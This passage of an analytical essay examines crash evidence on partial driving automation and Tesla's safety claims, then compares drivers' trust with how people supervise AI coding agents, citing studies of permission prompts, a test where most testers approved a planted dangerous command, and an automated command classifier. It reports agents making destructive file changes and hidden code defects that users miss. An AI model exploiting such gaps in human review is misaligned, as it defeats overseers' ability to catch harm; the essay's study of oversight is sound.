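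| Car and type of crash | Interstates and other limited-access roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue, hitting the vehicle ahead | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) |
| Rogue, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68 to 1.17) | No significant difference |

The first column shows that Rogues with ProPILOT had a quarter fewer of these crashes. But they also crashed less on slow local roads, where drivers seldom use it, so something else about the cars or their owners probably contributed to the difference. Better headlights may be part of the reason. IIHS (2024) found that Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have them, and the gap in lane-departure crashes was largest in the dark. But better headlights cut single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%, much less than the 43% nighttime gap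 on limited-access roads.

The local-road check isn't decisive either, because Cicchino had each group's total miles but not its miles on each type of road. If ProPILOT owners did more of their driving on highways, they would have fewer local crashes because they spent less time on local roads. The system's highway benefit would then be larger than the table suggests. IIHS president David Harkey compares partial automation to conveniences such as power windows or heated seats. That comparison fits what has been proved about these cars, but they date from 2013 to 2019.

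The study is even less informative about harm. Cicchino couldn't tell whether the automation was on during any of the crashes. She cites a trial in which Volvo drivers used their automation for 8% to 20% of highway miles on average, depending on the version. Suppose BMW owners used theirs for 10%, and the automation doubled their risk of leaving the lane during those miles. Their overall ratio would be about 1.10, well inside the interval in the table. Inattention could therefore have caused a good number of crashes without showing up in the study's results.

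### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA instead started from crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was on. It reviewed 956 of them before closing its investigation on April 25, 2024. It set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. NHTSA sorted the other 467 into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. Fourteen people died in these.
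- In 145, the car lost its grip, for example on a wet road, and left the lane.
- In 111, the driver seems to have switched off the steering by accident while the speed control stayed on.

The frontal crashes are the best evidence about attention. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long the hazard would have been visible in 109 of them. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers nearly 480 feet in five seconds. In 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

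These drivers had met Autopilot's attention requirements at the time, as we would expect if a driver can satisfy a wheel sensor without looking at the road. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's warnings did not adequately keep drivers attentive, and it called Tesla an outlier for combining weak monitoring with permissive automation. This work led to the recall described earlier.

The investigation provides strong evidence that inattention contributed to these crashes. The evidence that Autopilot made such crashes more common is weaker, because NHTSA had no comparison group, and people driving manually also hit stopped cars that they would have seen if they had been looking. NHTSA also could not work out a reliable crash rate, because the automatic reports Tesla receives are mostly of crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record.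 NHTSA did not sort the crashes by how long each driver had used Autopilot, so we can't tell whether familiarity with it contributed.

These findings are consistent with the MIT study in which Tesla owners were never late to respond. Those owners drove about 112,000 miles on Autopilot, far too few to expect a serious crash. An owner can take over in time on thousands of ordinary occasions and still be looking at a phone when a truck crosses the road.

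### Tesla's own figures

Tesla argues that its software makes driving safer. In late 2025, it reported one major collision per 5.1 million miles with Full Self-Driving on, according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter*. It reported one per 2.3 million miles for Teslas driven manually with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, and one per about 699,000 miles for the US average.

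Tesla's claim of seven times fewer major collisions compares the first figure with the last. But manually driven Teslas already do 3.3 times better than the US average, which can't be due to Full Self-Driving. Comparing Teslas using Full Self-Driving with manually driven ones leaves a factor of 2.2. Tesla calls this comparison within its own fleet the most direct, since the cars and the method of recording crashes are the same.

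Tesla's best evidence is its submission to European regulators, which makes that comparison separately for each type of road. Tesla reports that major collisions in 2025 were less frequent with Full Self-Driving by 69% on arterial roads, 50% on urban collector roads and 40% on local streets. EVwire gives the highway figure as 44.7%. Because the difference appears on every type of road, the greater safety of highways can't explain it. Tesla also counts any collision in which the software was on during the last five seconds, so a crash still counts if the driver takes over just before impact. On the most favorable reading, drivers have fewer crashes with the software on, even if some of them pay less attention.

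Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, thinks Tesla's public figures support no useful conclusions. He objects in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that new cars have. He adds that people may use the software where driving is easier, that owners who pay for it may be safer drivers, and that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it.

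Even on a single type of road, drivers may use the software on easier miles, and Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather or time of day. Suppose that hard highway miles, such as those in heavy rain at night, are five times as risky as easy ones, and that drivers use the software only on easy ones. If a fifth of manual highway miles are hard, manual driving will have 1.8 times as many crashes per mile as driving with the software. The software would then appear to prevent 44% of crashes, almost exactly Tesla's highway result, even if it prevented none. The 69% on arterial roads is harder to explain this way, because more than half of the manual miles would have to be hard.

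Cicchino cites work by Noah Goodall, who adjusted Tesla's earlier Autopilot figures for the amount of freeway driving and found that the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported. Stan's *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (2026) describes a Reuters review of figures that Tesla gave to Swedish and Dutch authorities, and says researchers called the figures misleading. The News International's *Tesla's FSD ‘32,000 lives saved’ claim challenged by experts* (2026) reports that Tesla used the figures to help win Dutch approval.

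### The federal record in 2026

Federal rules require carmakers to report certain crashes, including fatal ones, if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 such Tesla crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. That was the most in any month. The count doesn't show whether driving with the automation became more dangerous, because it doesn't account for miles driven.

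*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a pseudonymous newsletter article, reports that Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments rose by 160% on highways and 186% elsewhere in the first nine months of the year, and argues that crashes grew faster than miles driven. But the federal crash reports also cover Autopilot, while the article's mileage figures come from Tesla's reports on Full Self-Driving. City driving also rose from 36% to 42% of Full Self-Driving miles, which would raise the average crash rate even if the software and drivers were no worse.

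According to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*, NHTSA also opened nearly 50 special investigations between 2016 and June 2026 into individual Tesla crashes in which it suspected driver assistance was in use. About two dozen people died in those crashes. A separate inquiry into traffic violations by cars with Full Self-Driving began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, the car had entered an intersection on a red light.

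Three fatal crashes show how much the details matter:

| Crash | What the records show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Katy, Texas, June 2026 | The driver overrode Full Self-Driving by pressing the accelerator all the way down | Why the driver pressed it |
| Vineland, New Jersey, August 2026 | Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged; police said the driver lost control | What the driver and the system each did before the car left the road |
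| Mesa, Arizona, October 2025 | Driver assistance was engaged; the car was stationary in a freeway lane when a pickup hit it from behind | Why the car had stopped, and whether the driver was alert |

The Texas car crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver said the car had been in self-driving mode, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026), and police later arrested him for manslaughter. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirmed that he had engaged Full Self-Driving but found that he then overrode it. The car was going more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

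Full Self-Driving had been driving shortly before this crash, but the driver pressed the accelerator, so the crash doesn't belong with those in which the automation drove into a visible hazard while the driver did nothing. An account that left out the accelerator might lead someone to wrongly count the crash as an example of inattention, or to overlook that the automation had been driving if it left out Full Self-Driving. *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) reports that in December NHTSA rejected a petition about sudden acceleration covering an estimated 2.2 million Teslas, after finding no evidence that the alleged electronic fault caused the incidents it reviewed.

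The other two cases come from Electrek, which matched local news stories to Tesla's federal reports. Lambert found that news coverage of the crashes had not mentioned driver assistance (*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, 2026; *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, 2026). So news stories and police statements can omit its role. But Tesla redacts much of what it files, and the 30-second rule is broad. A driver going 65 mph could have taken back control half a mile before the crash, and the carmaker would still have to report it. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe further cases from the same investigation, where the records are also redacted.

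### What a crash can reveal about trust

Crash data can show when a driver braked, and a cabin camera may show where she was looking, but neither shows what she believed about the car. Suppose our commuter runs into a stopped truck without braking. She may have trusted the car to stop, fallen asleep, or been reading a message that she would have read in any car. Or she may have accidentally switched the automation off and thought it was still on, as seems to have happened in many of the crashes NHTSA reviewed.

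Overriding the system is just as ambiguous. A driver who presses the accelerator may find the car too slow, may have mistaken the pedal for the brake, or may expect the car to keep handling the steering and braking. Only the last is over-trust. Asking drivers afterwards doesn't help much, since those facing charges have a reason to blame the car.

Records from before the crash would be more informative. If the commuter had been looking away from the road for longer each month with the automation on, but not when driving manually, that would suggest she had grown complacent. A trust rating from the week before would also help, but crashes are so rare that researchers would have to collect ratings from a huge number of drivers to get one from somebody who later crashed.

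### The data that would settle the question

Researchers would need records of every mile driven, with the automation on or off, broken down by road, weather, traffic and time of day. They would also need records of every crash above a fixed level of severity, including those in which no airbag deployed, and of exactly when the automation went on or off. To test whether familiarity with the system is dangerous, they would have to know how long each driver had used it and which software version the car was running.

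Drivers choose when to use the automation, and those who save it for easy miles can distort a comparison of crashes with it on and off. A carmaker could avoid this by offering a free trial to a randomly chosen half of the owners who don't have the system, then comparing all crashes in the two groups, including those that happened with the automation off. Following both groups for a year, without major software changes, would show whether any difference grew as drivers got used to the system.

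The trial would have to be very large. Suppose the usual rate is one major collision per 5 million miles and the offer raises it by half. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 400 million miles in each group, or roughly 32,000 commuters like ours per group for a year. They could expect about 80 collisions in the group without the offer and 120 in the group with it. They would need many more miles if the effect were smaller, as it probably would be, since some owners would ignore the offer and others would use the system only occasionally. University researchers can't run a study of that size on their own, but Tesla's February 2026 figures are based on about 4.4 billion miles driven by its customers.

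## What drivers' experience suggests about trust in AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with many steps while a person supervises. Suppose our commuter is a programmer who gets to work and asks a coding agent to fix a billing error. The agent reads files, edits code and runs commands. It may stop before some steps and show a permission prompt, where she can approve or reject the step. She can also let it work without approval and interrupt if she notices a problem. As in the car, she is responsible for the result even though the system does most of the work.

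There is now enough evidence about people who use coding agents to check the comparison with drivers, though nearly all of it dates from 2026. Nobody appears to have published trust ratings collected repeatedly from the same users over months.

### People who make the comparison

On the Automotive Leaders Podcast in November 2025, Bryan Reimer of MIT argued that AI changes the nature of work instead of replacing it, and gave assisted driving as an example of automation that leaves him with a role to play. He didn't discuss how attentively people will perform that role.

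*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) compares today's agents to early automated cars that needed attentive drivers, and argues that people can intervene less as an agent proves reliable. The driving research gives a reason for caution, because a supervisor may relax after a few weeks without trouble, which is far too little experience to rule out rare failures.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are more pessimistic. They start from an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. They argue that supervising agents wears down the skills that supervision requires. They respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through a long plan, and that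 agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The objection deserves more weight than they give it, because drivers do seem to adapt in some ways, such as by using automation less in difficult conditions.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the largest source of evidence, analyzes use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A "turn" is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

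| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without any approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, because interruptions nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted.

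Experience may explain only part of the change. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so some people may have been slow to change the setting. Experienced users may also have given the agent harder tasks. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication in February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let the agent run.

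Interruptions could also rise without anyone becoming more watchful. As an invented example, suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each step and 21% when they don't. If the share of turns without approval goes from 20% to 40%, interruptions rise from 5% to 9%, because people who used to reject a step at the prompt now have to stop the agent midway. The gap between 1% and 21% is probably unrealistically large, but a smaller gap could explain part of the rise.

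Some users of AI agents say they have become less careful. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 34% said they had become less careful with permission prompts over time, and 32% said they watched less closely after several reliable runs. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. These findings rely on people's memories of how they changed, so they have the same weakness as Tesla owners' recollections of how much they once trusted Autopilot.

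### Where the comparison is strong or weak

Supervising an agent differs from supervising a car in five ways that could affect how well the driving findings carry over:

| Difference | Finding about drivers | Among agent users, it should be |
|---|---|---|
| Errors can stay hidden for longer | Drivers learn about common faults within weeks | Weaker |
| Most actions can be undone | Drivers keep using a system whose faults they can easily correct | Stronger |
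| Tasks vary more | Drivers match their use to conditions | Weaker |
| The model changes often | Experience with an old version can mislead after an update | Unknown |
| The supervisor may be unable to do the task | Drivers who notice trouble can usually take over | Weaker |

A driver feels the car drift within a second or two, but a programmer may not learn of a billing error until a customer complains. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 such defects with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. An agent can therefore fail without reducing its user's trust.

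Even an obvious failure may make people careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had visibly failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, it resembles the quick recovery of trust in the driving simulator after a car swerved out of its lane.

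People should be more tolerant of mistakes they can undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be higher. If each action in a 100-action task has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, there is a 55% chance that at least one will be. In practice, such actions probably cluster in certain tasks.

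Users take consequences into account. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. That is sensible, but it doesn't help someone who has turned the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval.

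Our commuter passes the same construction zone on every trip, but she may give an agent a particular kind of task only a few times, so she has less chance to learn which tasks it does badly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how much independence they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities for only 2%. This suggests that developers lack the clear, shared idea of where agents work well that drivers have about automation on highways and city streets. It doesn't show that developers ignore the task, because much of the remaining 70% could reflect individuals adjusting to particular activities.

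Cars may come to have the same problem. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) notes that when a car can converse and give advice as well as drive, the driver has several functions to trust. Researchers don't yet know how much trust in one carries over to the others.

The effect of model changes is harder to predict. Anthropic's Opus model went from version 4.6 to 4.7 to 5 between February and August 2026. In the earlier data, the longest turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, without a jump at each release. Anthropic takes this as a sign that capability wasn't the only cause and that growing trust may have contributed. If so, users may be carrying trust over from one version to the next, but nobody has measured whether they are right to do so, and the research on drivers leaves the same question open.

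Finally, drivers can normally drive the car themselves, but some people ask agents for code that they couldn't write or even read themselves. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend was statistically significant. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. Practice at supervising may not make up for being unable to do the work. If so, the skill loss that Mitchell and colleagues fear would matter more for agents than for cars.

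### Whether fewer approvals mean less oversight

Drivers' experience may mean that people can check automation less often and still supervise it well, which is the idea behind functional vigilance. Anthropic similarly argues that good oversight of agents depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring people to approve every action could add friction without making anyone safer. A programmer who lets an agent edit files freely and then reviews all the changes together may well catch more mistakes than one who approves forty edits separately.

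The strongest reason to doubt this is that users interrupt only when they notice something. If a user misses a bad command because she is reading email, the data don't show that she should have interrupted. The MIT study of Autopilot owners had the same gap.

Many interruptions also have little to do with catching dangerous errors. In Anthropic's sample, users stopped the agent to supply missing context or corrections in 32% of cases and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, while 34% cited a risky or destructive command. Fewer interventions can also reflect a better agent. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 in late 2025 while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

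Developers who give AI agents more independence don't seem to compensate with other precautions. Wu and colleagues found that these developers approved actions without close review more often, but didn't use safeguards such as restricted access any more often. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the finished code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. Code review can miss the harm from such actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

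So a drop in approvals and a rise in interruptions are both weak evidence of whether oversight has declined or held up. A better test would plant harmless errors in agents' work and record how many users catch them in their first week and again after six months. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors to monitor supervisors, but warn that employers could misuse the results for workplace surveillance.

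### Whether frequent prompts teach people to clear them

Drivers learned to satisfy Autopilot's reminders with a nudge of the wheel, and agent users may similarly learn to click "approve" without paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure is weak evidence of inattention by itself, because most commands are safe and an attentive user should approve nearly all of them.

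The same post describes a more informative experiment. The company had an outside vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The best argument against the lesson is that, in the same data, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on, before the session could have taught them much. The later decline of 12 percentage points is small compared with that initial failure. The testers may have brought the habit from earlier work. They may also have had little reason to care, because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the later group could include more people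 who were clicking quickly all along.

The content of a prompt may matter more than how often prompts appear. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a user can reject a plan just because she prefers another approach, but people evidently don't approve everything they see. A plan is also easier to judge than a line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 31 of its reports to prompts that displayed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files.

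Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines instead of trust. A system that learned from past clicks to approve similar requests automatically could therefore treat fatigue as trust. Asking users to write rules in advance has problems too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approval of each action and with automated review. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, the experiment's 113 participants set most of their rules to "ask", and the rules blocked less overreach than either alternative.

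A Level 2 car still needs a supervising driver, but Anthropic has largely replaced Claude Code's permission prompts with an automated classifier that blocks risky commands. The classifier has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 14, 2026, so rates of approval-free use from before and after that date are not comparable. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission designs, objects that users may have little or no control over automated reviewers of this kind.

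The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, but the gap between the classifier and the human testers is very large. The testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so adding human approval of every step would have raised the total blocked from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

When most of an AI agent's bad commands are blocked, the programmer using it is like a driver on an open highway. She sees few failures, and one that reaches her may be unlike any she has dealt with before. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.
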